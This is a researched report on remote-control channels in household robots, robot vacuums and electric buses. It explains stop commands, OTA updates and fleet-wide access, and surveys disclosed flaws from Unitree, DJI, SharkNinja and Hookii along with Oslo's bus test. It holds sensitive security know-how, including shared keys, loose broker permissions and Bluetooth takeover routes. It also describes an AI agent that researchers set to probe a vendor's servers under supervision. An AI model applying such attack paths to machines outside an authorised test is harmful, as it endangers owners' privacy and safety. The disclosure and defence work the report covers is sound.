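# Remote control of household robots and connected vehicles by makers and governments

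## How a maker can reach a robot after it is sold

A connected robot is a machine that stays in contact with its maker over the internet. Robot vacuum cleaners with a phone app commonly work this way, as do many robot lawn mowers, humanoid robots, new cars and electric buses. The contact can last for years after the sale. The machine sends data to the maker, and the maker can send new software or instructions, including an instruction to stop.

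The *vendor* is the company that makes or sells a device and runs the online services it uses. An *operator* is an organisation that runs many machines it did not make, such as a bus company. A *fleet* is all the machines that one vendor or operator can reach through the same systems.

The market researcher IDC's counts add up to about 53 million cleaning robots shipped from January 2025 to June 2026. IDC (2026) counted 32.72 million in 2025. It counted another 8.9 million household cleaning robots from January to March 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *IDC：第一季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货893.6万台 同比增长36.7%*, and 11.2 million from April to June, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), put sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million in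 2025, up 37%, from a sample of suppliers that it does not scale up to the whole industry. Shipments are only a rough guide to robots in use, since some of these machines are still in warehouses and many older ones still run. The cheapest models may also have no network link.

Humanoids are far rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025, all for commercial and professional work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a looser estimate from Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds were installed in 2025. By his estimate, only the low thousands were doing any work, and most of the rest were bought for entertainment. None of these figures separates out private homes. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July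 that NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, was due to reach its first American households only at the end of 2026. The number of humanoids in homes is therefore probably tiny compared with the number of vacuums.

### What passes over the link

*Telemetry* is data that a device sends to its vendor about its state, position or surroundings, such as battery level, error codes, a floor plan and sometimes camera images. Telemetry does not control the device, but anyone who reads it can identify machines by location or activity. That would help someone who wanted to stop the buses in one city and leave the others running.

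A *remote command* is a message that makes a device act, stop or change a setting without replacing its software. When an owner who is away from home taps "start cleaning" in an app, the command usually goes to the vendor's servers and then to the vacuum. The vendor's staff can send a stop command through the same servers.

An *over-the-air (OTA) update* is new software sent to a device over a network and installed without a workshop visit. It can do everything a remote command can, and more, because it can change which commands the machine accepts and how it responds to them. It can also stop the machine by accident if the new software fails to start.

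*Cloud dependence* is a design in which a device loses functions when it cannot reach the vendor's servers. A robot vacuum, for example, may still start when its button is pressed but lose its map, schedule and app. The vendor can disable these functions without sending anything to the device, by closing an account, refusing a login or switching off a server it no longer wants to pay for.

The most direct form of control is *teleoperation*, in which a person operates the machine from afar. The robot sends video to the operator and receives movement instructions many times a second. The federation notes that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need teleoperation. The $20,000 NEO works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). An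 operator can steer a robot anywhere its body can go, within any limits its software sets on speed and force. If the connection drops, the robot has to come to rest safely by itself, so cutting the link is also a way to stop it.

A *remote-command channel* is any link through which someone other than the user can update, instruct or disable a device. A *fleet-wide command* is a single command or update sent to all or most of a fleet.

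### The path of a stop command

Suppose an owner phones the vendor because a home robot's arm keeps hitting a cupboard, and a support worker decides to stop the robot. Vendors' systems differ, but a common arrangement works as follows.

A worker at the maker logs in to a staff console, ideally with a password and a code from a second device. The console is an internal web page that lists robots by serial number. The worker finds the right robot and presses a stop button, and the login system checks whether the worker's role includes stopping robots. The limits on that role depend on the maker. One maker might let a support worker stop a single robot, and only after the owner has read out a code, while another might let any engineer stop any number of robots.

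The console passes the request to the vendor's servers. They look up the robot, log the request if the vendor keeps a log, and turn the button press into a short message containing the robot's serial number, the instruction to stop and the time. The servers then send the message to a *message broker*, a program that routes messages to devices. Each robot subscribes to a named topic at the broker, typically one that includes its serial number, and the broker forwards whatever arrives on that topic. Many connected devices use a protocol called MQTT for this. If the robot is offline, the broker can hold the message and deliver it when the robot reconnects.

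When the robot started up, it opened a connection to the broker, and it has kept it open since by sending a tiny message every minute or so. The broker sends the stop command over that connection, so it does not have to search for the robot.

A communications program on the robot receives the message and checks it. At a minimum, it confirms that the message has the right format and carries this robot's serial number. A stricter design also checks the time or a running counter, so that nobody can record an old command and replay it, and verifies a digital signature from the server that issued the command. Without the signature check, the robot accepts whatever comes over the encrypted connection, so anyone who controls the broker can control the robot.

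The main computer then has to work out how the machine can stop safely. This is easy for a vacuum, but a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power, so it should crouch or sit first, and a car at motorway speed needs somewhere to pull in. The main computer finally sends targets to the *motor controller*, a small processor that sets the current in each motor hundreds or thousands of times a second. If the target is zero speed, the arm halts. The target contains no information about whether the command came from the owner, the robot's own obstacle sensor or an office on another continent.

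These parts exist in machines on sale. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and found a cloud message broker, persistent connections to outside servers, a master program that starts and stops the others, and a motion controller under it. Finding these parts does not prove that Unitree's staff can use them to stop a robot.

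A home firewall rarely blocks a maker's commands to a robot, because the robot opens the connection. The firewall in an ordinary home router blocks connections that start outside the house, but it lets devices inside connect to almost anything and receive replies. Without those replies, no web page would load. The router treats a stop command from the maker as one of these replies. Because the command is encrypted, the router also can't distinguish it from other data, such as a weather forecast.

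An owner can cut the robot's connection to the vendor by blocking its internet access, but this also stops security updates and, if the robot depends on the cloud, disables functions the owner paid for. Blocking only the vendor's known addresses can stop working, because vendors often rent servers whose addresses change. Putting the robot on a guest network protects the other computers in the house but still lets the robot connect to the vendor. A car or bus usually has its own mobile-network connection, so its traffic doesn't pass through the owner's router.

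### The path of an update

An update travels over the same kind of outbound connection, with more steps at each end.

1. Engineers build the update. A build server turns their source code into a single file for each model of robot. Someone who can alter the code at this point alters what every robot of that model will receive, and the later checks will not catch it.
2. The vendor signs the file with its *signing key*, the secret that marks software as genuine, so that devices will install it. A program first computes a hash of the file, H(f), a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the signing key k to produce a signature, s = Sign(k, H(f)).
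3. The vendor publishes the file and its signature on download servers and sets a rule for which robots should get them. The rule can name a model, a country or a single serial number. In a *staged rollout* the vendor sends the update to a small share of the fleet first and pauses to look for faults.
4. The robot downloads the file, either because it checks for new versions on a schedule or because a message from the broker prompted it.
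5. The robot verifies the file. It holds a public key p, which the vendor stored in it at the factory and which can check signatures but cannot make them. The robot computes H(f) afresh and tests whether Verify(p, H(f), s) comes out true. A good design also rejects older versions, so that nobody can bring back a hole that the vendor has already closed.
6. The robot installs the new software, often in a second storage area while the old version still runs in the first.
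7. The robot restarts from the new copy. If that copy fails to start, a well-designed robot returns to the old one. Without such a fallback, a bad update can leave the machine useless until someone repairs it by hand.

The verification in step 5 proves that whoever signed the file held the signing key and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not prove that the software is safe, that the vendor's management approved it, or that all customers received the same version.

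How much an update can change a robot depends on the software that controls its movements. In older vacuums, engineers wrote the rules of movement by hand, and an update would typically add a feature, such as a new cleaning pattern, or fix a fault, such as getting stuck on a rug. In many newer robots, a neural network turns camera images and spoken requests into movements. What the network does depends on its weights, a large file of numbers set during training. A vendor can replace that file alone, and the robot may then behave differently in every room of the house, even though its body, app and menu are the same.

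Updates to a robot's neural network are harder to review than updates to ordinary code. An engineer can often tell what a changed line of code will do by reading it, but nobody can yet do this reliably for millions of changed weights. A reviewer has to test the robot instead and hope that the tests include the situations that matter. If the network runs on the vendor's servers, which receive images from the robot and send back movements, the vendor can change the robot's behaviour without sending it an update.

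Buyers of home humanoids are in effect counting on such replacements. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (July 2026) judged that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores, so much of what its owners are paying for has to arrive later as software. Unitree advertises continuous updates for the G1. In *SoK*, a review of humanoid security research, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) divide a humanoid into seven layers, from the motors and frame through sensing, data processing, middleware and decision-making to applications and contact with people. They list update channels among the features that distinguish humanoids from older computer-controlled machines, and warn that an attack on one component can spread harm to the others.

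### From one device to the fleet

Someone who breaks into one robot has, at first, one robot. Whether the access spreads depends on what that robot shares with the others.

If a vendor puts the same password into every robot, anyone can buy one, take it apart, extract the password and use it wherever else a login accepts it. Giving each robot its own secret limits the damage to that robot. Shared secrets are not all equally serious. Mayoral-Vilches found that a single key protects configuration files on all G1s, but there is no evidence that this key opens a login or signs updates.

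Every robot connects to the same broker by design, and the broker's access rules determine who may send to which topic. If the rules are tight, a secret taken from one robot works only for that robot's own topic, but if they are loose, any logged-in device can publish to any topic, so an intruder can command other people's robots by changing the serial number in a message. Under either set of rules, an administrator of the broker can reach the whole fleet, as can an intruder who steals the administrator's account.

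A stolen signing key is worse, because every robot that relies on that key will accept the thief's file as genuine. The thief still needs a way to deliver the file, for example through the vendor's download servers. To recover, the vendor has to give the robots a new public key, but if they accept only the old signing key, that update must be signed with the stolen key. Cryptographers have ways to split a key among several holders so that none of them can sign alone.

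One broker or key can give access to a very large number of machines. Roborock (2026), a Chinese vendor, said it shipped 5.8 million cleaning robots in 2025. Five vendors (Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova) accounted for 75% of robot vacuums shipped worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to 박's report on IDC data. A vendor may divide its robots among several regional systems with separate keys, in which case one stolen key gives access to fewer of them.

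### Why vendors keep the channel, and who else could use it

Vendors have good reasons to keep the link. Some software flaws come to light only after the sale, and a robot that cannot receive a patch stays open to attack. American regulators have acknowledged this. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-made advanced robots on its *Covered List* of equipment judged an unacceptable security risk, which prevents new models from being authorised for sale. But *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the FCC allowed security updates for already authorised devices to continue until 2029. Vendors can also use the link to make safety repairs. If a battery overheats when it charges too fast, the vendor can lower the charging limit on every unit overnight, whereas a recall by post would take months and miss many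 owners. A vendor can also locate or lock a stolen machine, and its support staff can read an error code without sending a technician.

A vendor needs only telemetry to locate a machine or read its error codes. To patch the machine, change its charging limit or lock it, the vendor needs the power to change or stop a machine in someone else's possession. People outside the vendor's management can also have this power. An employee with access to the console or the build server can misuse it or type the wrong serial number by mistake. Suppliers may have access too, such as the company that hosts the vendor's servers, the maker of a communications module with its own update service, or a contractor whose staff operate the machines remotely. If the vendor goes bankrupt, whoever buys its assets may also acquire the keys that control the machines.

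A government with legal authority over a vendor, or over a supplier on its territory, can order that company to send a command or sign a file, and the robots will process the result like any other. The government needs no technical access of its own. An intruder has to steal access, usually through a staff login, a badly protected server or a secret copied from a robot bought in a shop. The US security determination behind the FCC's listing cited potential hacking and supply-chain risks among its reasons, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC adds advanced robotic devices to the covered list*.

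## What security researchers found inside household and legged robots

Most of what outsiders know about these links comes from people who bought a robot, read the software on it and recorded what it sent. News reports often call their results "backdoors", without distinguishing whether a channel exists, whether a stranger can use it, and whether the vendor has misused it. A researcher with one robot can usually determine whether a channel exists. To show that a stranger can use it, the researcher has to gain access to a robot through it, preferably one whose owner has agreed. Misuse by a vendor is much harder to detect from outside, because an improper command looks the same on the network as a routine one, and the records that would distinguish them are on the vendor's servers.

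### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an analysis of the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021 at prices from about $2,500. They had studied the software on their own dogs and tested their findings on each other's. They found a program that starts when the dog is switched on and, once the dog is online, opens a tunnel to CloudSail, a Chinese remote-access service that companies normally use to maintain industrial equipment that is hard to reach. A tunnel is a private link that passes through the routers between two computers, so a person at the far end can work on the dog as if both were on the same home network.

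The group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) issued the formal notice of the flaw, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). The CVE number identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of software flaws. According to the notice, the robot dog's documentation did not mention the tunnel, and Unitree did not ask owners whether they wanted it.

Unitree could use the tunnel, and so could anyone with a valid API key, a secret code that a program presents to an online service in place of a password. Makris and Finisterre had recovered such a key. CyberInsider reported that they could use it to list the connected dogs with their internet addresses, open a tunnel to one, watch through its cameras and use its control page without logging in. If a dog still had its factory password, an intruder could also take over its onboard computer and move on to other machines on the owner's network. But changing that password would stop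 some of the dog's own scripts from working properly because they depend on it, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

The key gave access to every connected robot dog, but CloudSail's data showed that only two of the 1,919 dogs that had ever connected were still active, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Most connections had come from Chinese addresses, and others from the networks of universities such as MIT, Princeton and Waterloo. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* described the flaw as critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists an official score of 6.6 out of 10, or "medium". AHA!'s own tentative score was 6.1, partly because an attacker needs the key first.

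Accounts also differ on how quickly Unitree acted, because they count from different starting points. AHA! wrote that the company withdrew the key two days after the report, while heise online wrote that it took more than a year. On 2 December 2023, almost sixteen months before the key was withdrawn, someone warned Unitree on Twitter about a backdoor they suspected but had not confirmed. Makris and Finisterre published their confirmed findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day. AHA!'s timeline lists a silent fix on 23 March, while Unitree says it changed the key on 24 March, a difference that time zones may explain. Unitree says it shut down the whole tunnel service on 29 March.

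In a reply printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree accepted that the flaw was real but rejected the word "backdoor". The company said that the cloud provider, not Unitree, had issued and stored the key, and that hackers had obtained it illegally. It said the tunnel let customers steer their dogs remotely, a feature it called common among robots on the market. It argued that it had not hidden the program, because any owner who logged in to the dog could see the files. It added that a Go1 stays offline unless its owner connects it, that very few were online, and that the later Go2, B2, H1 and G1 never used this service.

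Only two dogs were active, which fits the claim that few were online. The argument that the tunnel service wasn't hidden is weaker, since few buyers of a robot dog will log in to its onboard computer and read through the directories. Unitree also pointed to a user agreement for the service on a website. The researchers had also found a website, with what looked like an unfinished payment page, and asked whether Unitree had once planned to sell remote control to the public and dropped the idea. If the cloud provider stored the key, as Unitree says, a second company could have accessed customers' dogs.

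### What the Unitree G1 sends home

Unitree's G1 humanoid does not use CloudSail, but it has its own permanent connections. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025, *Cybersecurity AI*) recorded ten minutes of the data sent over these connections. The robot encrypts this data before sending it, so they intercepted it inside the robot, just before encryption.

In the recording, the robot sent Unitree a report of 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds. Each report contained the voltage and temperature of the battery cells, the robot's tilt, the torque and temperature of every joint, the software services that were running, and processor and memory use. The robot connected to the servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. The owner received no notice of the connection or the reports.

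The paper also gives a data rate for the main connection, 1.03 megabits a second, and this does not match the reports. A report of 4.6 kilobytes is 36.8 kilobits, and

36.8 kilobits ÷ 300 seconds ≈ 0.12 kilobits a second.

The stated rate is about 8,400 times higher. At 1.03 megabits a second, the robot would send almost 39 megabytes in the five minutes between reports. The paper does not explain the difference. The researchers may have measured the speed only while a report was being sent, which would take about 36 milliseconds at that rate. But they also describe a steady rate of 0.39 megabits a second to another server, which a brief burst would not explain. Their measurement may also have included other traffic.

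The gap matters because one megabit a second is enough for compressed video, while 0.12 kilobits a second is too little even for speech. The robot's microphones and camera stream continuously to an internal network, and its software includes an Amazon toolkit for sending video to the cloud. The researchers write that their limited inspection did not allow them to confirm surveillance through these channels, and they did not show that sound or pictures left the house. Their abstract nevertheless calls the robot a trojan horse, and the longer report by Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits to outside servers. The recorded reports do not support that. A more immediate risk is that anyone on the same local network can listen in on the internal streams, because the robot does not encrypt them.

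The three researchers also installed an AI agent on the robot's processor and had it look for ways into Unitree's servers. The servers refused an anonymous login. The agent prepared to log in with the robot's certificate, but the researchers stopped there for ethical reasons, so they did not establish whether an attacker could use one G1 to reach others through the cloud. They rated the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no hard-coded secrets, although the same paper describes keys that Unitree built into every unit.

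### Takeover from Bluetooth range

The owner's phone usually sends the household's Wi-Fi password to a new robot over Bluetooth, so the robot has to accept messages from a phone it has never connected to before. Several vendors handled this badly.

In an early example, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 that an attacker could take over Ecovacs robot vacuums by Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones. A later US government advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, confirmed that someone within Bluetooth range or with suitable network access could in some cases gain complete control. According to GCVE's entry on one of the flaws, *CVE-2024-11147*, Ecovacs derived each robot's administrator password from its model and serial number, so an outsider could work it out.

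On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published details of a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the US government's record of the flaw, traces it to firmware that the models share. All these robots used the same built-in encryption keys. A person nearby who knew the keys could run any program on the robot with root access, which gives full control of its computer.

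The researchers warned that an infected robot could use its own Bluetooth to find others in range and infect them without human help. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes Makris describing the proof-of-concept attack they released, which only restarted the robot. They had demonstrated the takeover and inferred from it that the attack could spread.

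The researchers had first written to Unitree in May 2025, and by their account the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris was also worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and had not replied to a warning.

More flaws emerged in 2026. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a fellow researcher bought a Go2 with their own money, spent seven days attacking it and found two ways to gain root access. One worked without a login for anyone on the same network, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) notes that a program planted this way survived a restart. Another Go2 flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, followed in October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists no known attack that uses it.

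In August 2026 Laflamme published a new Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU, the research version of the G1. This time an attacker needed a key specific to each robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave that key to any customer who requested it, without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested robot-to-robot spread on two G1s in one room. That is better evidence than the 2025 argument that an attack can spread between robots, though a test on two robots is far from an outbreak.

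Unitree responded faster this time, adding the ownership check in July, before Laflamme went public, and releasing firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack. Laflamme had not tested the new firmware, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), but he praised the company's security team and received $6,700 in rewards.

The broadest comparison is *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers used an AI tool to examine three consumer machines and reported 38 flaws: 17 in the HOBOT S7 Pro window-cleaning robot, 12 in the Hypershell X motorised walking aid and 9 in the Hookii Neomow robot lawn mower.

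The window-cleaning robot accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone. The team sent it 16 different commands without logging in, including commands to its motors and water spray. They concluded that an attacker within about 70 metres could switch off the suction while the robot clung to a window, but they did not report making one fall. The robot's update service also accepted harmless test data without a valid signature.

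The Hypershell X is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that its user straps on to help with walking. Anyone in Bluetooth range could connect and send it commands, including ones that control the motors. The team describe the danger to the wearer as potential. From reading the code, they suspected that a number-handling error could reverse a motor's settings, but they did not reproduce it. They did retrieve owners' email addresses and usage histories from the vendor's servers, and they found a login to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 messages.

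### One login, many machines

An attacker using Bluetooth can reach only nearby machines. In three other cases, researchers reached machines in other people's homes because the vendor's servers did not properly check who was sending requests.

An unprotected maintenance service on the Hookii mower gave the team full control of their own unit. On it they found a login to the vendor's message broker that was the same in every Hookii mower. The broker's administrator account still had its default password, and the team used that account to list 267 connected mowers and confirm that they could send commands to any of them. They do not report moving a stranger's mower. The human operators had instructions to step in when tests extended to a vendor's cloud.

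The researchers could also see what the mowers sent. Their own mower reported its location every 30 seconds without encryption. It also had a mobile-network modem that bypassed the home router, and the owner could not turn the modem off through any documented setting. The broker's records showed that an unidentified client on a Slovenian internet connection had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded 725 megabytes. The paper does not establish whether this was an intruder, a business partner or someone else with a reason to connect.

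The Romo vacuum, made by the Chinese drone maker DJI, had a different weakness. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an AI engineer in Spain, wanted to steer his new Romo with a video game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicates with DJI's cloud, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. His app logged in with his own vacuum's token, a code that should have given him access only to that machine. Instead, DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He could watch live camera feeds, switch on microphones and assemble floor plans of strangers' homes. He took the discovery to the technology site The Verge.

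DJI told Popular Science (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*) that it had found the flaw itself in late January and fixed it with two updates, on 8 and 10 February. But DroneXL (2026), citing The Verge, reported that a DJI spokesperson declared the flaw fixed shortly before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data, including a Verge journalist's test unit. The first update had not reached all of DJI's servers. Azdoufal also found at least two other flaws, and The Verge withheld the details of one because it was so serious. DJI later paid him $30,000. It launched a successor to the vacuum in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*).

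Each vacuum from Shark, a brand of the American company SharkNinja, has its own certificate, a digital credential that identifies it to the cloud. SharkNinja had not restricted what a certificate could do, so a researcher who goes by tokay0 was able to use the certificate from one vacuum to run commands with root access on another that he had bought. He also opened the second vacuum's live camera.

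Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he then watched one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of them (44%) answered a probe. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* says the answers indicated that those vacuums supported the remote-command feature. He did not take over any of them, so the figure is an estimate of how many an attacker might have reached in that region.

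tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026 and published it in mid-July, after SharkNinja had missed a date it had promised. He recorded a fix on 20 July, twenty weeks after his report. SharkNinja made the change in its cloud, and owners did not have to install anything. That suggests the feature that runs commands on the vacuums is still there, and that SharkNinja has only narrowed who may use it.

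Forged updates could also give attackers access to many robots. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how Unitree protects its update files. Attackers can obtain what they need to undo this protection and alter an update that a robot will still trust. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in late February 2026. At that time, there was no publicly documented way to get such a file onto a robot without its owner noticing.

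### AI tools and slow repairs

With the help of an AI coding assistant, Azdoufal accidentally found the security flaw on DJI's servers while working on something else. A specialist could have found it without AI.

The March 2026 study tested the same idea more deliberately. Its tool, CAI, received only the name of each product. It searched for network and Bluetooth connections, probed them for weaknesses and wrote attacks, while human operators guided the work and intervened for safety. The three examinations took about 7 hours in total. The team estimated that human experts would have needed 33 hours, almost five times as long.

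That comparison is loose. The team say their times are approximate and not controlled measurements, and the 33 hours is an estimate. The one human exercise they describe in any detail, by an outside team working on the Hypershell, took about 5 hours and produced similar results. Many of the flaws were elementary, such as missing logins and default passwords, so finding them partly reflects how poorly the vendors had protected these products.

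The lead authors also have a commercial interest. They work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security and develops CAI, and they conclude that robots need AI-based defences. They graded the severity of the flaws themselves. They also chose not to apply for CVE numbers, arguing that the catalogue does little to get products repaired, so outsiders had one less chance to check the list. The evidence for two of the 38 flaws comes only from reading code, and the team saw one data leak once and could not reproduce it.

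By December 2026, Anthropic's security researchers had found that its Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, rediscovered 11 of 21 known bugs of a kind that older automated tools often miss. They also found more than a hundred new ones in one part of Linux, the operating system that the Hookii mower runs. Vendors can use the same models to look for bugs before they sell a robot.

Many published robot flaws have no confirmed fix. The March 2026 team tried to contact all three manufacturers, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws. Modern Robotics reports that 167 of the 255 robot-specific flaws in it could be exploited over a network with no login and no action by the user. Just under half of the 255 (127) had confirmed evidence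 of a fix, compared with 90% of the AI software flaws in the same database. Some vendors may have made repairs without announcing them, as Unitree did with the Go1 key.

These counts can't be used to rank brands or countries, because researchers examine what they can get hold of. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The circle of researchers is also small. Makris and Finisterre found the Go1 tunnel and the 2025 Bluetooth flaw and co-wrote the G1 paper, and Laflamme co-wrote the March 2026 study. American products, including the Shark vacuums, have similar problems. INCIBE has published three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces and made by the American company Ghost Robotics. One flaw let anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop without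 a login, and INCIBE had no fix to report.

### Whether vendors misused their access

None of these researchers caught a vendor spying on a customer or sending a hostile command. The Go1 came closest to prompting such an accusation. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the US House committee on China, called its tunnel an intentional breach of national security. Makris, who had found the tunnel, told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had simply been sloppy. He and Finisterre argued that Unitree should not have installed it without telling the owner, whether or not anyone had abused it. Their complaint about consent is fair, but it doesn't show that Unitree watched anyone.

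The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring. The G1 recording lasted ten minutes, and a vendor that wanted to watch a particular customer would have no reason to do so through a robot in a security laboratory. The flaws also indicate that vendors have the means to watch customers. Azdoufal could look into strangers' homes because DJI's systems could send live video from them to anyone they identified as the owner. TechSpot concluded that makers of smart-home devices, and potentially their employees, can get the same view with the right credentials. A stricter check on tokens keeps out people like Azdoufal, but it does not limit DJI's own staff. Customers have to rely on the company's internal rules, unless the vacuum encrypts its video so that only the owner's phone can read it.

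Sometimes the machine itself keeps a trace, as with an iLife vacuum whose owner reported finding a remote shutdown command in its log.

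## Tests of whether buses and cars can be stopped remotely

A bus operator can investigate a vendor's remote access more easily than the owner of a robot vacuum can. It runs many similar vehicles, can take one out of service for testing, and can demand documents before signing the next contract. It also has more at stake, because one command to the whole fleet could leave a city without buses.

### Two buses inside a mountain

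Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, carrying passengers on over a million journeys a day. In August 2025 (a photograph in Newsday is dated 14 August), it tested two electric buses inside a mine in Sandvika, west of Oslo. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer that sold 17,149 buses abroad that year, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. The other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter chose the two to represent the range of its fleet, which included more than 100 Yutong buses.

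Møller explains in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* that the engineers studied the buses in a mine that blocked all radio signals, to avoid outside interference. They wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures to unauthorized people, and whether the manufacturer could use its connection to affect the bus itself.

Ruter has changed its account of the buses' cameras. In autumn 2025, it wrote in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the cameras had no internet connection and that there was no risk of the buses transmitting images. By June 2026, it wrote in *How we work with preparedness and security* that the cameras do send images over the internet, through a retrofitted system, and only to the operators. This is not evidence that Yutong can watch passengers, but it does mean that the privacy of the images depends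 on the security of the system that receives them.

The engineers found a more serious weakness in the Yutong's software link. The manufacturer can connect to each bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update its software and diagnose faults. This connection also reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. Cutting the power would stop an electric bus even without access to its steering or brakes.

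Ruter described a path from the mobile network to the battery controls that could, in theory, let the manufacturer stop the buses. It did not report sending a stop command along that path, and it found no evidence that anyone had misused the access. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), went further and wrote that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off.

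Ruter's experts also found flaws in a Chinese software-update platform whose clients include Yutong. The provider has since addressed them, but Ruter has not said what an intruder could have done with them. Operators of Yutong buses have to trust the platform's provider as well as Yutong.

The VDL bus had no over-the-air updates, so engineers had to connect to it physically to change its software. Ruter called the bus "not that interesting" for this reason.

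### Why the test compared connections and not countries

The Chinese and Dutch buses differed in age and connectivity as well as origin, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of where they were made. For that, Ruter would have needed a new European bus with OTA updates, or a Yutong without them. The new Mercedes eIntouro, a European bus, also accepts OTA updates, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*.

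The test does support a conclusion about connectivity, because the engineers traced the access to the battery to the mobile update link, which the VDL bus did not have. A European manufacturer that built the same link would have the same access. Ruter now writes that its findings concern the technology that connects modern buses to the internet, not where the buses come from.

Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, likewise wrote in its August 2026 consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, that these weaknesses can affect all types of modern bus, including those that are not electric. Replacing Chinese electric buses with Chinese diesel ones would therefore not improve a city's security.

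The ministry nevertheless treats the country of manufacture as relevant, for reasons that tests in a mine could not confirm or refute. Norway's national security authority judges that hostile activity is easier to prepare when almost the whole supply chain lies in a country with which Norway has no security cooperation. The ministry thinks it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch cyberattacks on Chinese vehicle brands. It worries more about concentration. Norway's roads administration estimates that buses from countries outside Norway's security partnerships will make up about 60% of the total by 2033 unless the government acts, and an attack on one supplier could then disable a large part of the national fleet.

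### What Yutong denies

Yutong told the newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control of its buses was "technically impossible", Sustainable Bus reported. It said the telematics unit, which handles the mobile link, has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong added that it stores data from EU vehicles in Frankfurt, but this has little bearing on remote control, since a server there can forward a command sent from anywhere.

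Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, also seemed to contradict Ruter. It told the Associated Press that advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had presented the Norwegian findings at a conference, and that the findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

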